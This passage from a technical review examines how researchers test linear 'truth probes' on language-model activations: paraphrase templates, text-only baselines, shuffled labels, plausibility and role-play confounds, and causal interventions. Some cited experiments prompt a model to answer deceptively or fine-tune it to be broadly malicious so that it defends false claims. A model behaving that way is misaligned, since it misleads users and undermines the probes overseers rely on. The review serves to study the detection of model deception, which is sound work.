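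The share compares four components with one, so it would be 80% if all five mattered equally. It also depends on how relevant the five personas are to the questions, and photography has little to do with dark traits. Some of the versions aren't quite equivalent. Only one of the instructions tells the model to answer "in a way that matches your description", and one version of the photographer's description replaces putting off financial reviews with "financial struggles". The study measured answers from fairly small models and did not look at activations.

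The answer words in contrast pairs correspond to the option symbols in multiple-choice questions. A researcher who rewords the statements but always uses the same instruction and the answers "Yes" and "No" may be varying the parts that matter least.

### Building paraphrases into the fit

A researcher can fit a probe to many templates and penalise it for scoring them differently, instead of testing a finished probe on many templates. In 2023, EleutherAI, an AI research group, worked with outside collaborators on such a method, called VINC (variance, invariance and negative covariance), or VINC-S when it also uses labels.

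The method starts with k paraphrases of each proposition and the same number of paraphrases of its negation. For a direction w, the invariance term is

I(w) = average over propositions of [Var(w·x⁺) + Var(w·x⁻)]

where each variance is taken over the paraphrases of one proposition, with x⁺ and x⁻ as the activations for the affirmed and negated versions. If every paraphrase of a claim gets the same score, I(w) is zero. VINC-S then looks for the direction of length 1 that maximises

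α·V(w) − β·I(w) + γ·N(w) + σ·S(w)

V is the variance of the propositions' average scores. N is large when a claim and its negation get opposite scores. S is the separation between examples labelled true and false. The researcher chooses the four weights, and a single eigenvalue calculation then gives the best direction, as in Schouten and Bloem's method.

Suppose the average scores have a variance of 4 along one direction and 9 along another, and the variance between paraphrases is 1 along the first and 7 along the second. The variance of the average scores alone favours the second direction. With α and β both 1 and the other weights 0, the first direction scores 4 − 1 = 3 and the second scores 9 − 7 = 2, so the first is preferred.

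EleutherAI tested the method on the "quirky" models of Mallen and colleagues. It fitted probes to easy questions in Alice's truthful contexts and applied them to harder ones in Bob's untruthful contexts. Averaged over all layers, the method's best settings had an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.630 for the difference between the average true and false activations and 0.611 for PCA on the differences between the halves of each pair. EleutherAI wrote that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful" and called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful.

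The test's design may have limited how much the invariance term could help. The researchers had already erased linear information about which paraphrase a text used, and they averaged every probe's scores over all the paraphrases. Averaging alone removes much of the variation that the term penalises. They also read the activations at the answer, a position that the models' finetuning had not covered.

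Even if it worked perfectly, the invariance term would only protect against features that change from one paraphrase to the next. Plausibility, sentiment and the mention of an animal usually stay the same when someone rewords a sentence, so a probe that tracks them can have an invariance loss of zero. A high generalizability coefficient has the same limitation. Kishore showed this by simulating ratings from three models and four prompts, with a built-in bonus for longer answers. The average rating still had a coefficient of 0.93 and agreed well with human raters.

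### A rule for choosing and reporting templates

How many templates a study needs depends on what it concludes. If a probe will only ever run with one template, the researcher should test that template on many statements and limit the conclusion to it. For any broader claim, the following rule is a reasonable starting point:

1. Write about ten templates before looking at any scores. Kishore recommends six to ten and Noël's more favourable estimates are nine and ten, though none of these figures comes from truth probes. Vary the instruction, the answer words and the layout, and include bare statements if the conclusion is meant to cover them.
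2. Ask two other people to check that every template asks for the same judgement.
3. Run every template on the same statements in every model, and estimate the variances. If V_mt/V_m is 5, a coefficient of 0.80 will take at least 20 templates. With only three or four models this estimate is rough, so give its uncertainty too.
4. Publish the full text of the templates, the score for each one, and the layers, tokens and other processing choices. An average alone would have hidden the change of sign in Noël's results.
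5. State in how many templates the conclusion held. If it held in all ten, up to about a quarter of similar templates could still contradict it, at 95% confidence and assuming that the ten are a random sample.

Researchers who want to use only the best template should choose it on one set of labelled statements and report its score on another.

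## Ruling out surface cues, plausibility and unused information

Extra templates and balanced cells can't separate truth from a feature that matches it in every cell. Plausibility and popular belief, for example, both match truth in all eight texts about cats. Phrasing causes the same problem if true answers are written in one style and false ones in another. Researchers therefore need controls that measure how much of a score features other than truth could produce, and test texts in which those features don't match truth.

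### A classifier that sees only the text

The easiest control is a classifier fitted to the text alone. If it predicts the labels as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence about the model's internal state. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) adopts this test as a rule and reports each probe's margin over the strongest baseline, such as a classifier on word counts or a constant guess.

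Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, applied the control to the two-answer version of TruthfulQA, which pairs each of 790 questions with one true and one false answer. The labels are therefore balanced, but the wording differs between true and false answers. A negation such as "No" opens 25% of the true answers and 6% of the false ones, and the word "nothing" occurs in 61 true answers and no false ones. This is partly natural, because the questions are about myths and "nothing happens" is often the right answer.

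The researchers fitted a logistic regression to six features of each answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much hedging it contains, its word count, its average word length and how varied its words are. The classifier's input did not include the question, yet it was 68.9% accurate, with an AUROC of 0.715. Without the two negation features, the AUROC fell to 0.592. The researchers then removed the pairs that contributed most to these cues until the AUROC was 0.528, which left 476 pairs.

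To see whether classifiers on a model's activations use such cues, Namjoo and colleagues wrote 131 new pairs with the cues reversed. The false answer is long, hedged and opens with a negation, while the true one is a short, plain assertion. Another 131 pairs have naturally written answers. The table shows how often a classifier picked the true answer of a pair, for four of the nine models tested:

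| Model | Reversed cues, fitted to all pairs (%) | Reversed cues, fitted to cleaned pairs (%) | Natural answers, all pairs (%) | Natural answers, cleaned pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7 | 45.0 | 63.4 | 61.1 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7 | 63.4 | 64.1 | 61.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5 | 58.0 | 61.1 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8 | 63.4 | 66.4 | 63.4 |

Llama's 26.7% is well below chance, so its classifier had learned to favor answers that look like TruthfulQA's true ones. Cleaning helped significantly in five of the nine models, but it only brought Llama's classifier close to chance. These classifiers used final-layer activations, averaged over all tokens for models like Llama. Individual words probably influence those activations more than they influence the final token's activations in a middle layer, which most truth probes use, so an ordinary probe may be less affected.

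A text-only control with six features can miss other cues, so a low score doesn't prove that a dataset is free of surface cues. A very strong classifier may instead score well by using factual knowledge. Namjoo and colleagues mention a 4-billion-parameter model that reached 83% on TruthfulQA after training on the answers alone, and some of that score probably comes from knowledge. The baseline should be able to learn style but not facts, which makes word counts a reasonable choice. A logistic regression on word counts learns nothing from the eight texts about cats, since every word occurs equally often in true and false texts.

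On freely written text, probes often outperform text classifiers by only a small margin. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a word-count classifier detected sycophantic answers from Gemma-3-12B with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91 on two datasets, 0.01 to 0.03 below the activation probes. For Llama-3.1-8B the gap was 0.03 to 0.08. Even a clear margin doesn't show that a probe is independent of wording, because it could use the same cues plus some additional information. Texts with misleading cues are a harder test. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes on 220 such texts, though for a different property, the capabilities a request calls for. The probes on Llama 3.1 8B were 79% accurate and the better text classifiers about 62%, so these probes had picked up more than wording.

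### Random directions and shuffled labels

Roger's untrained probes, which averaged about 75% on some easy datasets, show that a high score needn't come from the fitting. A simple model explains how a random direction can do so well. Suppose that the centred differences between the halves of the pairs consist of a truth signal and noise spread over many dimensions, and that truth accounts for a share v of their total variance. If the researcher always picks the better sign, random directions have an average accuracy of

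½ + arcsin(√v)/π

The random baseline is 60% accurate when truth makes up a tenth of the variance, 75% when it makes up half and 90% when it makes up nine-tenths. A strong random baseline therefore means that the feature separating the two labels is very prominent, but it doesn't show what that feature is. If the true answers were all negations, random directions would detect negation just as easily.

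Shuffled labels test whether a probe has memorised its data. A linear probe on 4,096 numbers can fit almost any labelling of up to 4,097 texts, so perfect accuracy on the fitting data may mean nothing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured memorisation in probes that identify parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. Their control task assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference, which they call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's 0.1-point advantage on the real task may therefore only reflect its greater capacity to memorise.

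For truth probes, the equivalent is to give each base proposition a random label and use that label in every template. If a probe fitted to these labels scores above 50% on the test set, some propositions have probably leaked from the fitting set into the test set. When every test proposition is new, the probe can't predict random labels better than chance, so the control provides no further information.

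Shuffling within groups is more informative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict from a model's state partway through its reasoning whether it will reach the right answer. The success rate depends on how far the reasoning has got, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. With truth probes, a researcher could shuffle the labels among texts with the same template, polarity and answer word. The control probe could still use these three features, so any lead the real probe had would have to come from something else.

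*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the random tags in the original control make an unnatural task, for which the best model is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the random tags drops substantially when the language model has random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, which makes differences in selectivity between models or layers hard to interpret. The control still works for comparing two probes on the same activations, but it can't rule out plausibility, because shuffling the labels breaks their link to plausibility as well as to truth.

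### Labels that the answer alone cannot predict

When a model writes its own answers, the correct ones may be shorter or more direct than the wrong ones. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, designed labels to stop probes from using this. They sampled answers to trivia questions from three small models, appended "True" or "False" to each answer, and trained probes to predict whether the appended word was right:

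| Answer | Appended word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | Agrees |
| Correct | False | Disagrees |
| Wrong | True | Disagrees |
| Wrong | False | Agrees |

With all four rows equally common, the answer alone predicts the label only half the time, and so does the appended word. The researchers fitted small neural networks to one dataset, TriviaQA, and tested them on two others. For comparison, they trained ordinary probes to predict correctness directly from the end of the answer. The AUROCs were:

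| Model | HaluEval, ordinary | HaluEval, balanced | PopQA, ordinary | PopQA, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.654 | 0.745 | 0.541 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.694 | 0.710 | 0.642 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.607 | 0.678 | 0.585 | 0.573 |

The balanced probes did better in five of the six comparisons. On TriviaQA itself, the ordinary probes did better in Gemma and Llama, as we would expect if they relied on cues specific to that dataset. But Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may not fully explain these results, because the two kinds of probe also read different tokens.

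They also say that to beat chance, a probe must combine the appended word with the model's own representation of correctness. That is too strong, because any feature correlated with correctness can take the place of that representation. Suppose that 70% of the correct answers are short and 70% of the wrong ones are long. A rule that predicts agreement when a short answer is followed by "True" or a long one by "False" is then 70% accurate on the balanced set, although length alone doesn't predict agreement. This rule is again the interaction ds, which a neural network probe can compute even if the model doesn't represent it. In these experiments, the neural network probes beat the linear probes in five of the six transfer tests. A text-only control for this design therefore needs to include combinations of the appended word with length and style.

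### Truth and its near relatives

Other rivals are closer to truth than length or negation, and a text-only classifier may miss them because detecting them takes knowledge of the world. Each needs texts on which it disagrees with truth:

| Rival | Test text | True? | Score if the probe follows the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | "Botanically, bananas are berries." | Yes | Low |
| Support from the context | "Every mammal lays eggs. Dogs lay eggs." (second sentence) | No | High |
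| A character's belief | "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", in the role of Darwin | No | High |
| What most text says | A misconception that people repeat more often than they correct | No | High |

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) offers a useful design for ruling out plausibility. It fitted grammaticality probes to plausible sentences and tested them on implausible ones. A probe that had learned which sentences sound acceptable should have failed on the implausible sentences, but accuracy fell only slightly. A truth probe fitted to ordinary facts could likewise be tested on surprising truths and plausible falsehoods. The test is fair only if the model has learned the surprising facts. If only the facts it answers correctly are kept, truth again matches the model's answer, so some of the prompts should also instruct it to answer wrongly.

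*Support from the context.* In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured how placing premises before a statement changed a probe's output. In one example, the premise is that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and the statement answers a question about when the city's days are shortest. They fitted a logistic regression probe on Llama2-7b to statements without premises. For statements that followed from their premises, the probe's average probability was 0.50 without the premises and 0.78 with them.

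When the prompt instead labeled the true premises incorrect, the average was 0.59. It should have stayed near 0.78 if the probe reflected only the model's own knowledge, since the premises are true however the prompt labels them, and fallen to 0.50 or below if the probe reflected only the prompt's labels. The probe therefore seems to reflect both. Much of the change in its output did not come from inference, since premises made of random characters had 1.04 times the effect of the real ones, and unrelated premises had 0.90 times the effect. Fitting the probe with premises present lowered these figures to 0.52 and 0.58. Researchers should check how a probe responds to nonsense of the same length before concluding that it responds to evidence.

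*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether a probe follows the beliefs of a character the model is playing. Llama 3.3 70B played 15 characters. The study compared false statements that people of a character's era believed, such as the one about the aether, with false statements on the same topics that they would have rejected. After fine-tuning, the model identified as the character in 98% of its answers, but the probe's score for the era's false beliefs rose by only 0.05, to 0.43, on a scale where ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. If the probe followed the character's beliefs, that score should have moved much closer to 1.

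Fine-tuning that made the model broadly malicious moved scores further than role-play training did, adding 0.28 to the score of false claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities. When challenged, this model also defended 56% of a wider set of false statements, compared with 14% of the era's beliefs after role-play training. So the shift under role-play doesn't seem to be small because the probe always gives the same reading.

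Role-play still lowered scores less for the era's beliefs than for the matched falsehoods, for all 15 characters under both prompting and fine-tuning. Sturgeon and colleagues argue that the probe isn't just detecting what the character would say, because the direction separating the two kinds of falsehood has a cosine of −0.003 with the truth direction. As with the transfer results of Ying and colleagues, however, scores along two directions can be related even when their ordinary cosine is low. Sturgeon and colleagues also caution that the probe may track coherence or likelihood. A score of 0.43 is high for false statements. The matched falsehoods had similar scores, so being believed in the era can't explain the high score, but the chat format or the plausibility of historical claims could.

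A probe that seems to detect truth may instead detect what most text says. This may be the hardest alternative to rule out, because a truth direction can form from it alone. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues trained a one-layer network on sequences of two facts, each made of a subject and an attribute. In 99% of the sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. "Correct" meant only that the attribute was the one that usually followed the subject. The network memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches. After about 7,500, a linear probe could suddenly separate true sequences from false ones. This separation helps the network predict the second attribute, because if the first is wrong, the second is random.

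Large language models may well represent more than how often a claim appears in text, but a clean linear separation between true and false statements doesn't show that they do. Bao and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own probes, since pretraining consists largely of imitating human text. Common misconceptions are the natural test, if researchers check how often text repeats each one and how often it corrects it. If the model never learned the correction, a low score for the true statement reflects missing knowledge and is little evidence about the probe.

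### Does the model use the direction?

A probe can also find information that the model never uses. Interventions like those of Marks and Tegmark test for this by changing the activations along the probe's direction and letting the remaining layers compute the answer. If this changes the answer more often than similar changes along random directions do, the probe's direction affects what the model does.

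Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested the general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues in Gemma-2-9B. The prompt instructed the model to judge factual statements deceptively, answering "True" or "False". At layer 20, the researchers split each activation into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes an activation as a sum of a few active features out of 16,384. They removed either the whole truth direction or 16 features at a time, and counted how many answers changed:

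| What they removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score when active | 17.6% |
| 16 features that align with the direction and also influence the answer | 12.1% |
| 16 features that align most with the direction | 6–7% |
| 16 random features | about 1% |

The direction affects the answers, but the probe's weights poorly predict which parts of it matter. The most aligned features moved the probe's score three times as much as those in the third row but changed only about half as many answers.

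It is less clear that the effect is related to truth. In a run with 800 statements, removing 16 features of the third kind changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues take this consistent direction as a sign of causal control. Part of the imbalance arises because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times and "False" only 90 times. As a share of those original answers, 12% of the "True" answers changed and 4% of the "False" answers did. The remaining difference could come from the removal itself, since subtracting features that are usually active shifts most activations the same way. That could push answers towards the word "False" regardless of the statement's content. Setting each feature to its average instead of zero would reduce this problem.

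A second kind of intervention swaps part of an activation between two prompts. If B is a matrix whose columns span the chosen part of activation space, the new activation is

h′ = h_base + BBᵀ(h_source − h_base)

The model then continues with the base prompt, but with the source prompt's values in that part. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) used such swaps to study how Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini handle negation. Each prompt gives one or more assumptions, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA". The model answers T, F or U (unknown). They hypothesize that the model first checks whether an assumption and the claim describe the same event. If they do, it multiplies the two polarities, so that agreement gives T and disagreement gives F.

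For each variable, the researchers learned a 64-dimensional part of the activation and checked how often a swap produced the answer the hypothesis predicts. They used several checks per variable and report the worst result. For Qwen3-8B:

| Variable | Last token of the claim | Token before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity of the claim | 88.1% | 13.3% |
| Polarity of the assumption | 70.2% | 15.3% |
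| Whether the two polarities agree | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Whether the events match | 90.7% | 62.9% |

The separate polarities have identifiable effects at the end of the claim but hardly any just before the answer, where their agreement still has a strong effect. This suggests that the model has combined them by then. Scrambling the part for agreement lowered accuracy by 60 to 64 points more than scrambling a random part of the same size. The part the researchers had learned from "did not" also worked for other negations, including "failed to", with at least 98.3% success.

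The format confound remains because, whenever the events match, agreement means the answer T and disagreement means F. The swap may therefore be changing the model's decision rather than a representation of polarity, and Doan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish the two in this setting. When the source prompt described a different event, a swap that should have preserved the answer did so in only 11.0% of cases at the end of the claim and 0.1% just before the answer, so the learned part doesn't have a fixed meaning across contexts. Truth here also means support from the context, since no real-world fact determines whether John visited PlaceA.

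Schouten and colleagues measured the effect of an intervention on later statements rather than on the model's answer. They moved the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" in layers 8 to 14 of Llama2-13b. This lowered the probe's probability for statements that followed from the premises, by up to about ten percentage points, and raised it for statements that the premises contradicted. This is good evidence that later processing uses the direction. But the researchers moved the activations at the word "correct" and the full stop after it, so they may have made the representation of "correct" more like that of "incorrect" without changing how the model represents the truth of the premise.

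If intervening on a single probe's direction doesn't change the answer, that doesn't prove the model doesn't use truth either, because the intervention can leave most of the information intact in other places. When Roger removed the direction that CCS had found in UnifiedQA and fitted CCS again, accuracy fell only from 92% to 91%. Removing the difference between the average true and false activations lowered it to about 50%.

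An intervention can separate truth from format only if the two would lead to different changes. If the prompt randomly assigns the letters K and L to "true" and "false", moving an activation towards truth should favour K on some trials and L on others, while a letter preference would favour the same letter every time. Negated statements can likewise separate truth from the base proposition. The researcher should also ask an unrelated question, such as how many words the statement has, and check that the intervention doesn't change the answer. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a similar criterion: if moving along the direction makes an irrelevant word like "elephant" more likely, the direction affects more than truth.

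None of these checks rules out that the direction represents plausibility instead of truth. A model may use plausibility to judge truth, in which case making a statement seem more plausible would also make the model call it true, regardless of the answer letters or polarity. Before intervening, researchers therefore need to fit the direction on data that includes surprising truths and plausible falsehoods, so that it is less likely to represent plausibility.
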